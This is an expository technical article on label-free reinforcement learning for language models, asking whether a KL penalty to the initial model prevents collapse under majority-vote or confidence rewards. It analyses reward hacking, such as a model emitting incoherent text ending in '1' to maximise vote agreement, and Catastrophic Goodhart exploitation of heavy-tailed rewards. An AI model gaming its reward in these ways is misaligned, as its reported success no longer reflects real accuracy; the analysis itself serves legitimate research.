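# Does a KL penalty to the initial model stop language models from collapsing when they train on their own votes or confidence?

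## How a model trains on its own answers, and what the reference model is for

Label-free reinforcement learning methods train language models without an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and the training program computes a reward from those answers alone. A response is rewarded for matching the most common answer, or according to how confidently the model produced it. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train reasoning models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check each final answer. Answer keys are expensive to write, and for problems at the edge of human ability there may be nobody who can write one.

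Accuracy often rises early in such training, sometimes as fast as with a real answer key. The model may then collapse, meaning that its true accuracy falls and stays low while the reward it earns from its own answers stays high or keeps rising. The KL penalty, a standard safeguard against this sort of drift in reinforcement learning on language models, penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed copy of itself. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says that when label-free training works at all "remains unsettled". A good part of the uncertainty is how much the KL penalty contributes.

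### One training step with votes

When there is an answer key, the training program samples several responses to a prompt, called rollouts, and extracts the final answer from each. It gives a response a reward of 1 if its answer matches the key and 0 otherwise, then makes higher-reward responses more probable and lower-reward ones less probable. Without a key, the program instead compares each answer with the most common answer among the rollouts.

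Two algorithms published in 2025 established the method. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on the test questions without their answers. This raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called their version Self-Rewarded Training, or SRT. They applied it mainly to ordinary training sets, the largest with 17,398 problems, but also to test questions.

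Suppose a model generates eight rollouts for a single prompt. (SRT draws 32. TTRL draws 64 for the vote, then trains on 32 of them to save computation.) A parser extracts the final answer from each rollout, and SRT leaves any rollout without a readable answer out of the vote. If four rollouts end in 42, three in 36 and one in 7, the vote makes 42 the pseudo-label, the answer that counts as correct for this step. "Majority vote" in this literature means the most common answer, as Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *JURY-RL*, so 42 does not need more than half the votes. The four rollouts with 42 get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0.

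The program next converts rewards into advantages, which tell it how far and in which direction to push each rollout. The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each rollout with the answer 42 gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. The table compares these advantages with those an answer key would give if the correct answer were 36.

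| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward by vote | Advantage by vote | Reward by key (36 correct) | Advantage by key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.77 |
| 36 | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | 1 | +1.29 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.77 |

SRT uses RLOO, a close relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and skips the division. On the same votes, RLOO gives +0.57 and −0.57.

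Finally, the program updates the model by raising the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowering it for every token in a rollout with a negative one. GRPO also clips the update, so once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value in the model that generated the batch, moving it further no longer improves the objective. Clipping restrains each step, but it doesn't limit how far the model can move over a thousand steps. The next time this prompt comes up, the program takes a new vote among rollouts from the updated model, which now produces 42 a little more often.

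In the example, the vote and the key agree on the reward of only one rollout in eight, the one that ended in 7. A wrong vote usually makes fewer rewards false than that. Zuo and colleagues distinguish label accuracy, the share of pseudo-labels that are correct, from reward accuracy, the share of individual rewards that match those an answer key would give. On AIME 2024, their model began with a label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92%. They call the reason a "lucky hit". Most rollouts gave scattered wrong answers, so they failed to match even a wrong label and correctly received zero. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the base model's predictions. This protection weakens as more rollouts agree on the same wrong answer. If every rollout is wrong, the share of false rewards equals the share of rollouts that gave the winning answer, whether that is a sixth or nine tenths.

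Voting also stops providing a training signal once all the answers agree. When seven of eight answers agree, GRPO gives the one that differs an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. When all eight agree, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula that Chen and colleagues give adds a small constant to the denominator.) A unanimous group therefore contributes no reward gradient, whether its answer is right or wrong. If the loss includes a KL penalty, that penalty is then the only source of gradient for the prompt. Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that this is why their runs on small test sets stabilized: the model soon gave unanimous answers to all 30 problems of AIME 2024 and had little left to learn from. A large training set keeps supplying prompts on which the votes still differ.

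### Rewards for confidence

A second group of methods scores the model's certainty instead of taking a vote. At each position in a response, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the reward measures how concentrated those probabilities are. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) collects the formulas. Below, a response has T tokens, the vocabulary has V tokens, and pₜ(j) is the probability of token j at position t.

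Self-certainty is the average KL divergence, a measure of distance that the next part defines, from a uniform distribution U to the model's own:

self-certainty = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·V)) Σₜ Σⱼ log(V · pₜ(j))

Entropy minimization rewards low uncertainty at each token. Its reward is the average entropy with the sign reversed, so that zero is the best possible score:

token-entropy reward = (1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜ(j) · log pₜ(j)

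The sequence-probability reward is the probability of the whole response, the product of the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote:

sequence probability = p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T)

A toy vocabulary of four tokens is enough to compare them. In each row below, the token the model wrote has the stated probability at every position, and the other three tokens split the remaining probability equally. Logarithms are natural.

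| Response | Self-certainty | Token-entropy reward | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens, each at 0.70 | 0.43 | −0.94 | 0.49 |
| 2 tokens, each at 0.97 | 2.08 | −0.17 | 0.94 |
| 4 tokens, each at 0.70 | 0.43 | −0.94 | 0.24 |

All three rewards rise with confidence, whether or not the answer is correct, but their side effects differ. In this example, doubling the length halves the sequence probability but doesn't change the two averages. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that a model trained on sequence probability drifted towards very short answers. With entropy rewards, they saw repetitive text instead, since repeating likely tokens lowers the average entropy. Self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero.

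The best-known method of this type is Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It keeps GRPO unchanged except that it replaces the 0-or-1 rewards with self-certainty scores. Because these scores vary continuously, a group of rollouts that agree on the final answer generally still produces nonzero advantages, whereas a voting reward would make them all zero.

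### What the penalty measures

The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) says how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the reference model, a copy whose weights stay fixed. For a prompt x, the sum runs over all possible responses y:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the trained model puts probability on responses that the reference model considers unlikely. Training with a penalty then aims for the largest possible value of

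E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E[r] is the expected reward and the coefficient β sets the price of drift. To get a feel for the units, ignore the reasoning and look only at final answers. Let the reference model give 42, 36 and 7 with probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, as in the vote above, and let training move these to 0.9, 0.075 and 0.025. The divergence is 0.37. At β = 0.005 the move costs about 0.002, in a currency in which one matching vote is worth 1. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and differences in wording and reasoning add to the bill.

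The reference model is usually the model that training started from, but not always. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that replaces the reference with the current model at the start of each round. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model from the previous step. A KL penalty to a reference that is updated during training limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can end up from the initial model.

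The distinction matters when reading reports that a KL term prevented a collapse. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without its KL term got worse over training when rewards were sparse. But the experiments trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the model that had just generated the rollouts. The result is good evidence for keeping consecutive updates close together, but it provides very little evidence about an anchor to the initial model.

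### Where the penalty sits, and how large it is

A training program can apply the KL penalty to the reward or to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes. The older practice is to subtract the penalty from the reward before computing the advantages. GRPO computes the advantages from the reward alone and adds the penalty to the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard placement in GRPO and notes that other versions exist.

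Whether the KL penalty goes in the reward or in the loss sometimes matters. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so programs estimate the divergence from sampled ones. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio log(π/π₀) of the sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this estimate gives the correct gradient on average when it is in the reward. When it is in the loss and the program differentiates it directly, its average gradient is zero, so the penalty would appear in the log but have no systematic effect on training. GRPO avoids this by using another estimate in the loss, π₀/π − log(π₀/π) − 1, which is never negative.

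Typical coefficients are small:

- *DeepSeekMath*, which trained with a learned reward model, used 0.04 in the loss.
- Intuitor uses 0.005 for mathematics and 0.01 for code, also in the loss.
- SRT uses 0.001. The main text of the SRT paper speaks of a "KL loss coefficient", but the appendix explains that the penalty went into the reward.

SRT puts the KL penalty in the reward and uses the GRPO-style estimate. *A Comedy of Estimators* describes the plain log-ratio as a special case because it gives an unbiased gradient when used in the reward. The β values of 0.001 in SRT and 0.005 in Intuitor are therefore not directly comparable, and comparing label-free methods by β alone can mislead.

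Many later recipes for training reasoning models have no KL penalty. One influential example is DAPO, which also gave its name to the large training set that SRT used. According to *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), DAPO removes the penalty on the ground that divergence from the initial model is acceptable in reasoning training. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO. *SPOGW* (2025) goes further, arguing that the penalty is unnecessary because models that learn long chains of reasoning move far from their starting point anyway. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the trained model and a reference model did not fit together in the memory of its developers' two H100 graphics processors.

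Dropping the penalty has a drawback even when the model trains with an answer key. *APO* (2025) compared models that reason about images and text, trained with and without the penalty. Those without it did better on reasoning tasks at most training steps, but those with it did better on general benchmarks throughout, and the paper attributes the difference to forgetting.

These arguments all assume that the reward stays accurate however much the model changes. An answer key marks 36 as correct throughout training, but a vote isn't guaranteed to stay accurate. The success of KL-free training with answer keys is therefore weak evidence for dropping the penalty in label-free training. Even so, He and colleagues use no KL penalty in their default label-free setup.

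### What an anchor can hold still

A KL penalty to the initial model discourages the current model from moving away from the initial one, but it doesn't directly determine which answer counts as correct. That label still comes from a vote among fresh rollouts from the current model, so if that model has drifted, the label drifts too.

One can instead fix the labels. The program runs the vote once with a fixed checkpoint and stores the results. Shafayat and colleagues tried this with the base model as the voter. The reward can move the trained model any distance from its starting point, but changes in that model's answers no longer change the labels.

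An intermediate option is to control the teacher, the model that produces the labels. In plain majority voting, the current model is both teacher and student. A moving-average teacher instead uses a slowly updated average of the student's past weights, so the labels can still improve or deteriorate, but only with a delay.

People loosely call all of these "anchoring", but they interrupt the feedback between model and label at different points. A run with frozen labels and no KL penalty anchors only the labels, while SRT in its basic form anchors only the model. Success with one kind of anchor does not show that another would have worked.

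### Two kinds of failure

Wrong consensus is confident agreement on an incorrect answer to a particular problem. If 36 is the correct answer, the vote above is an early stage of it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false but popular answer wins the vote, the reward reinforces it, and its share of the vote grows from round to round.

More rollouts do not necessarily make the vote more accurate. Wang and colleagues separate two causes of a wrong vote. One is sampling luck, when the model gives the right answer most often but the sample happens to favour another. The other is a model whose most frequent answer is wrong. For questions with two possible answers, they show that as the number of rollouts grows, errors from sampling luck become exponentially less likely, but if the model's most frequent answer is wrong, the vote becomes more likely to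 be wrong too. By their bound, if the model is right in 30% of its rollouts, a vote among 33 of them picks the wrong answer at least 92% of the time, and a vote among 65 at least 99%. During training this is indistinguishable from success, because the votes agree and the reward is high.

In single-answer collapse, the model gives the same final answer to every prompt. After 1,200 steps of SRT on the DAPO problems, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1. They point out that this policy is optimal under the vote reward, because its answers always agree and so earn the maximum on every prompt. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) calls this "global mode collapse" and attributes it to positive feedback on answers combined with the use of one set of parameters for all problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*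 (2026) also treats it as an effect of training on many problems together.

A model can have one failure without the other. Wrong consensus can occur on a single problem, and a model may reach it on a tenth of its training set while improving on the rest, so its average accuracy still rises. In single-answer collapse, the model fails problems it used to solve, including those where the vote had been correct. Some confidence rewards also produce intermediate cases of collapse, such as very short or repetitive responses.

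A KL penalty to the initial model might affect these failures differently. On a problem where the initial model already favours a wrong answer, the penalty pulls the trained model back towards a distribution in which that answer is still the most likely one. Against single-answer collapse, the penalty at least pulls in a useful direction, since the initial model did not answer 1 to everything. Calculation and experiment are needed to determine whether the pull is strong enough at the coefficients people use. The penalty might prevent collapse, only postpone it, or make no practical difference, and the outcome may depend on β, the number of problems, the kind of reward and the length of training.

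## Theory for a single problem: how strong the penalty must be

The penalty's effect is easiest to work out on a single problem, where there is an exact formula for the best possible policy (the model treated as a probability distribution over responses). The formula assumes that each response's reward stays fixed, the reference stays fixed, the model can take on any distribution, and training continues until it reaches the optimum. Actual training violates all four assumptions, but the formula still gives a rough idea of how large β should be, and relaxing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matter.

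### The optimum for a fixed vote

Take one prompt and write π(y) for the probability of response y. The task is to choose probabilities that add up to 1 and make E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) as large as possible. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation, which adds a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

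r(y) − β · (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that any other policy q falls short of this optimum by exactly β · KL(q ‖ π*). The optimum is therefore unique, and training with the penalty amounts to fitting the model to π*.

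A vote gives every response a reward of 1 or 0, so responses with the winning answer gain a factor of e^(1/β) over all the others. If the reference model gives the winning answer with probability p, the optimum gives it with probability

p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Suppose the reference model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30%, and other answers the remaining 30%. The wrong answer then wins the vote.

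| β | Wrong answer (0.40 in the reference) | Right answer (0.30 in the reference) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 0.99993 | 0.00003 |
| 0.005 | almost exactly 1 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ |

At β = 0.1, the model almost never produces the right answer. With 64 rollouts per visit to the problem, the right answer would appear about once in 460 visits. Intuitor's coefficient for mathematics is twenty times smaller, which would make the right answer far rarer, because its probability falls exponentially with 1/β.

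Running the formula backwards gives the β that holds the winning answer to a chosen share μ:

β = 1 / [ln(μ/(1 − μ)) + ln((1 − p)/p)]

To keep the wrong answer below half, β must exceed 2.47, which is nearly 500 times Intuitor's value. Dymetman uses this relation to argue that developers should choose μ and derive β from it, since the same β leads to different success rates from different starting points. A target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. This advice assumes an answer key. If the reward comes from votes, the 90% target measures agreement with the majority answer, even when that answer is wrong.

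Even a very large β only brings π* back to π₀, so when most of the initial model's responses are wrong, a strong penalty can preserve the correct minority but cannot make it the majority.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives every output a nonzero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse to a deterministic policy. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees a probability above zero, which could be as small as 10⁻⁸⁷. For the guarantee to matter in practice, β has to be of the same order as the reward.

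### What agreement costs

The same result can be stated as the smallest divergence from the initial model that makes the model unanimous. Deleting every response that ends in a losing answer and scaling up the rest in proportion achieves this minimum. Dymetman calls the resulting distribution the filtered model. In the example, each surviving response becomes 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as likely, so the divergence is ln 2.5 = −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 nats (a nat is the unit of divergence under natural logarithms). The divergence doesn't depend on the length of the responses, because the distribution of reasoning that leads to the winning answer doesn't change.

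At β = 0.005, those 0.92 nats cost less than 0.005 of reward. Going from 40% agreement to 100% gains 0.6. For unanimity to be no better than staying put, β would have to be 0.6/0.92, or about 0.65. (The optimum stops just short of unanimity at any β, because the price of each further increment of agreement rises without limit as the share approaches 1.)

This suggests that the penalty should be weak against a consensus the reference already leans towards and stronger against outputs it finds improbable. The formula bears that out, though at small β the difference is not enough to matter:

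| Share of the winning answer in the reference | Divergence at full agreement (nats) | Cost at β = 0.005 | Gain in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.0046 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.069 | almost 1 |

With β = 0.005, the penalty for switching to an answer that the reference gives once in a million attempts is only 0.07. Such an answer would never win a vote among the reference's own rollouts, but it might win one later if training on other problems makes it common. If the maximum gain in reward is 1, the penalty outweighs it only when the divergence exceeds 200 nats.

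Changing only the final answer cannot plausibly produce that much KL divergence, but changing the reasoning can. *Don't Peek at the Answer* contains a lemma stating that if a model reaches agreement by degrading its reasoning, and this changes a constant fraction of the token positions, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length. A thousand positions at 0.2 nats each would reach the 200 nats. The paper concludes that this makes such strategies unfavourable, but that is true only if β times the total divergence exceeds the reward gained. At SRT's coefficient of 0.001, the divergence would have to reach 1,000 nats to cancel a reward of 1.

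*ARMOR* (2026) explains the asymmetry by the direction of the divergence. KL(π ‖ π₀) averages over the trained model's responses, so it penalizes responses that are unlikely under the reference model, but not the loss of good responses that the reference model would have produced. The trained model can therefore narrow to a few kinds of response that the reference model already produces, with only a small penalty.

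Real networks may not be able to represent the filtered model, and then the outcome can be worse than the formula suggests. Dymetman shows this with a toy language of three tokens and sequences of length three, in which a sequence earns the reward if its first and last tokens match. The trained model sees only the previous token, so it cannot use the first token when it chooses the last. The reference earns the reward about 35% of the time. After exact optimization with β = 0.2, the model puts 97% of its probability on three sequences, each of them one token repeated three times. At β = 0.1 it puts 97% on one sequence. The filtered model, by contrast, gives about half of its probability to the six rewarded sequences that contain two different tokens. Another policy with the same limitation would have stayed much closer to the filtered model, but it earns less reward, and at small β the reward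 outweighs the penalty. Every reward in this example is correct. Dymetman predicts that, in general, a weak penalty pushes a limited model towards a handful of rewarded outputs, but presents this as a qualitative prediction and not a theorem.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the objective of maximizing expected reward, which favours concentration. The KL term only counteracts that pressure, so β has to be tuned. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, which makes the model choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. That would preserve variety among several rewarded outcomes, but a vote rewards only one answer, so it would not help the answers that lost.

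### Right and wrong majorities

The formula for p* does not depend on whether the winning answer is correct. If the right answer had the 40% share and the wrong one 30%, the table above would be the same with its two headings swapped, and the right answer would rise to 0.64 at β = 1 and to 0.83 at β = 0.5.

The penalty therefore limits improvement as well as damage. At β = 5, the probability of the right answer falls only from 0.30 to 0.28 when the vote is wrong, but it also rises only from 0.40 to 0.45 when the vote is right. At β = 0.1, the model gets nearly the full gain when the vote is right and nearly the full loss when it is wrong. Between those values, raising β reduces both the gain and the loss, and the average effect on accuracy depends on how many votes were right to begin with.

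Correct majorities may tend to be larger, and the penalty restrains small pluralities more than large majorities. Making a 90% majority unanimous takes a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the initial model, while making a 20% plurality unanimous takes 1.6 nats. At β = 1, the 90% majority ends at 96% agreement and the 20% plurality at only 40%, so if small pluralities are mostly wrong, the penalty does hold back the less trustworthy labels. At β = 0.1, however, both end above 99.9%, and the penalty no longer holds those labels back.

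The example also assumes that the same answer wins every vote. With few rollouts, it won't. If a program draws eight rollouts from the reference model, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one 55% of the time, they tie 16% of the time, and the right answer gets more 29% of the time. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, give a general bound for problems on which the right answer is the model's most likely one. With K possible answers, G rollouts and a lead of Δ over the runner-up, the vote fails with probability at most

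(K − 1) · exp(−G·Δ²/2)

The same argument applies when a wrong answer leads. With three possible answers and a lead of 0.1, as here, the vote needs about 1,060 rollouts for the bound to fall to 1%.

Early in training, then, sampling luck can give either answer the lead, and a fixed reference does little to undo it. A consensus on the right answer can sustain itself if rewarding that answer makes it more common than the wrong one. This requires 0.3 · e^(1/β) > 0.4, which holds for any β below about 3.5. A consensus on the wrong answer can sustain itself at any β, since the wrong answer leads even without a reward. Both are therefore stable at all the coefficients in common use, and the penalty does little to favor either one.

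### What changes under GRPO

The exponential formula assumes that the program maximizes plain reward minus a KL divergence. GRPO instead divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group, and the gradient of the penalty term in its loss differs from that of KL(π ‖ π₀). *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out where such training settles, ignoring clipping.

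They found that dividing the reward by σ, its standard deviation under the current policy, changes the effective penalty coefficient from β to β·σ. For a vote, σ = √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.49 when the winning answer has a 40% share, 0.10 at 99% and 0.03 at 99.9%. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the reward as the model approaches consensus.

When the current model has just generated the rollouts, the penalty's gradient matches that of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving those responses falls toward zero.

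With two possible outcomes and very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun obtain a closed form for the share of the rewarded answer:

p* = [2β²p + 1 + √(1 + 4β²p(1 − p))] / (2(1 + β²))

It also covers the running example, because all the losing answers have the same reward and keep their proportions to one another. The wrong answer's probability ends at 0.80 for β = 1, 0.93 for β = 0.5 and 0.996 for β = 0.1. Keeping it below 0.5 requires β above 5, twice what the exponential formula requires. At β = 0.005 it ends at 0.99999, and the right answer's probability is about 5 in a million, which is far more than 10⁻⁸⁷ but still far too low to win a vote.

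Group size also matters. With groups of two, the smallest possible, the wrong answer's probability ends at 0.63 for β = 1 and 0.997 for β = 0.005. Small groups are often unanimous, and a unanimous group gives no reward gradient to counter the penalty. But the practical conclusion hardly changes. Vojnovic and Yun point out that with β = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library, the result may mostly reflect the reward.

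### A reference that moves

He and colleagues proved the best-known theoretical result on label-free training, a theorem that majority voting drives the model to certainty. Write p⁽ᵏ⁾ for the share of responses that end in the majority answer at step k. The theorem has two assumptions:

- Majority stability: the same answer wins the vote at every step.
- Effective learning: p⁽ᵏ⁾ rises at every step.

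It concludes that p⁽ᵏ⁾ converges geometrically to 1, and that the model ends up as the initial model restricted to responses with the initial majority answer. Researchers call it sharpening when probability moves towards answers the model already prefers. This improves accuracy if those answers are right and entrenches the error if they are wrong.

He and colleagues begin with the usual objective and a reference model π_ref. When they apply the closed form to the vote, though, they put the current model π⁽ᵏ⁾ in its place:

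π*⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(y) = π⁽ᵏ⁾(y) · exp(rₖ(y)/β) / Zₖ

Each step now measures the penalty from the policy the previous step produced. Every full step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), so k steps with a moving reference have the same effect as one optimization against a fixed reference with coefficient β/k. In the running example at β = 1, the probability of the wrong answer rises from 0.40 to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97 over four steps and then approaches 1, whereas with a fixed reference it stops at 0.64. At β = 5, a fixed reference holds the probability at 0.45, but fifty full steps with a moving reference raise it to 0.9999.

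The assumption of effective learning fails for a fixed reference, because p⁽ᵏ⁾ stops rising once the model reaches the penalized optimum, where the reward and the penalty balance. The paper's argument that p⁽ᵏ⁾ must rise uses the gradient of the reward without the penalty. The theorem therefore describes training with no penalty, or with a penalty on the size of each step, and does not establish what happens when the reference is the initial model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes GRPO with a fixed reference, for rewards from a verifier. In that setting, the success rate follows a recursion that includes the reference's success rate at every step, and if it converges, it converges to a fixed point that depends on the reference's success rate.

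He et al. give the convergence rate as e^(−1/β), but their proof shows that this holds only if every update reaches its optimum. If each update covers a fraction η of the distance to its optimum, the remaining disagreement is eventually multiplied by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) at each step. This factor is 1 − η at β = 0.005 and 1 − 0.63η at β = 1, so with a moving reference, a 200-fold increase in β slows the final convergence by only about a third.

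The experimental support for the theorem comes from single problems. He and colleagues trained separately on each of four problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, with 1,024 rollouts per vote, in a setup that has no KL penalty by default. The majority answer's share of the rollouts grew from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% over 50 steps, and the majority answer never changed. A stable majority answer is expected with 1,024 rollouts, but the paper's larger runs use eight by default, and with eight the majority answer can easily change while its lead is small.

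In another test, He and colleagues held the rewards fixed: they sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, took the votes once, and made 1,024 updates on those same rewards. The voting reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell to zero. They take this as confirmation that the theoretical optimum is reachable, and it does show that fixed labels can produce full agreement. But the formula for one problem doesn't predict the drop to zero, because at that optimum the model would still solve every training problem on which the vote had been right, and the formula doesn't cover problems outside the training set. Explaining the drop requires considering how problems affect one another through shared parameters.

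At the coefficients people use, training on votes for a single problem ends up in about the same place whether the reference is fixed or moving. A fixed reference with β = 0.005 also leads to near-certainty. The choice of reference matters when β is around 1 or higher, and for rewards that behave differently from votes.

### Rewards for confidence

He and colleagues extend their analysis to other label-free rewards with a common formula:

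r = ψ( (s/|I|) · Σᵢ H(qᵢ, πᵢ) )

H(q, π) = −Σ q · log π is the cross-entropy between a comparison distribution q and the model's own distribution π. The sum runs over a set I, which contains either the token positions or a single distribution over final answers. The sign s is +1 or −1, and ψ is an increasing function. (The paper calls q the "anchor distribution", but it has nothing to do with the reference model.)

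| Reward | Comparison distribution q | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Uniform over the vocabulary | + |
| Token entropy | The model's own distribution | − |
| Sequence log-probability | All weight on the token written | − |
| Majority vote | All weight on the answer given | − |

For the rewards with a minus sign, He and colleagues sketch a general argument. More probable responses get higher rewards, so the update makes them more probable still, and the gap persists. They acknowledge that a full proof would need further conditions, one of which concerns length. When the reward is the average log-probability per token, the argument holds only if the responses compared are of similar length. For example, a response of two tokens with probability 0.6 each has a total probability of 0.36, slightly more than the 0.35 of a ten-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.9. But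 the shorter response has an average log-probability of −0.51, against −0.11 for the longer one, so the more probable response gets the lower reward.

If all responses have the same length L, one can calculate exactly what a fixed reference does. The calculation further assumes that the policy can take any form, that the penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀), and that the program does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Let the reward be the average log-probability of the tokens written, (1/L) · log π(y), as scored by the current model. Reward and penalty then both consist of log-probabilities, and the objective simplifies to

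(β − 1/L) · H(π) + β · E[log π₀]

where H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, a measure of how varied its responses are. If β is larger than 1/L, the objective favours some variety, and its optimum is

π ∝ π₀^(β/(β − 1/L))

If β is 1/L or smaller, the optimal policy is deterministic and always gives the reference's most probable response. If β is strictly below 1/L, every other deterministic policy is also a local optimum, so training may get stuck on a response that is not the reference's most probable one. Reinforcement learning treats the score as a constant within each update, but this does not affect the result for this reward, because the omitted part of the gradient averages to zero.

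There is no such threshold for votes, where the optimum changes smoothly with β. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, also studied a case without a threshold. In their theory of sharpening, the self-reward comes from the frozen base model, for instance log π₀(y), so it stays fixed during training. With a KL penalty, the optimum is π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β, or 1 + 1/(βL) if the reward is averaged over the response's L tokens. It becomes deterministic only in the limit as β goes to zero. The table compares the exponents for responses of 1,000 tokens, where an exponent of 1 would leave π₀ unchanged.

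| β | Exponent when the current model scores | Exponent when the frozen model scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.11 | 1.1 |
| 0.005 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | deterministic | 2 |
| 0.0005 | deterministic | 3 |

Here, coefficients of the size people use do make a difference. Even an exponent of 1.25 can have a large effect, because long responses differ widely in probability. If one response is 20 nats more likely than another under the reference, the exponent adds 5 nats to the gap, which multiplies the ratio by about 150. Still, the exponent is limited, whereas with a moving reference it would grow without limit. At β = 0.005, it would grow by a factor of 1.2 with every full step and pass 38 after twenty.

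Huang and colleagues treat sharpening as a goal. They want the model to produce its most probable response reliably, since finding that response can be computationally hard even when scoring it is easy, and the KL-penalized objective is one of their methods for doing this. Their guarantees concern how closely training approaches the response with the highest self-reward. Whether that response is correct has to be tested, and they report some encouraging evidence. Across seven models and six tasks, sampling 50 responses and keeping the most probable one often beat greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step. For one small model on mathematics problems, correct responses had noticeably higher probabilities than incorrect ones. On problems where incorrect responses are more probable, the same training would make the model produce wrong answers more reliably.

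GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which changes the threshold from 1/L to 1/(L·σ), where σ is now the standard deviation of the rollouts' average log-probabilities per token. L·σ is the standard deviation of their total log-probabilities, so the threshold no longer depends explicitly on length. If that standard deviation is 20 nats, the threshold is 1/20 = 0.05, ten times Intuitor's coefficient for mathematics.

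The spread also changes during training. It can grow at first, because raising a distribution to a power above 1 increases the differences in log-probability. But as the model concentrates on one response, the spread shrinks to zero and the threshold rises above any fixed β. Under these assumptions, a model that gets close enough to a deterministic policy will stay there whatever the value of β, though the calculation doesn't show that every run gets that close. GRPO's own penalty would leave a little probability on other responses, as it does with votes.

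### Rewards without an upper limit

For some rewards, a KL penalty can fail at any strength. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error, and finds that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

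Such a policy rarely produces responses with extreme rewards, but it does so more often than the reference. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² under the reference. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million responses. Raising that to once in a thousand responses adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Raising the frequency of rewards above 1,000,000 to once in 100,000 responses also adds at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.00016 nats. The policy behaves like the reference almost all the time, so its true utility may be no better than the reference's, even though its average reward can be arbitrarily high.

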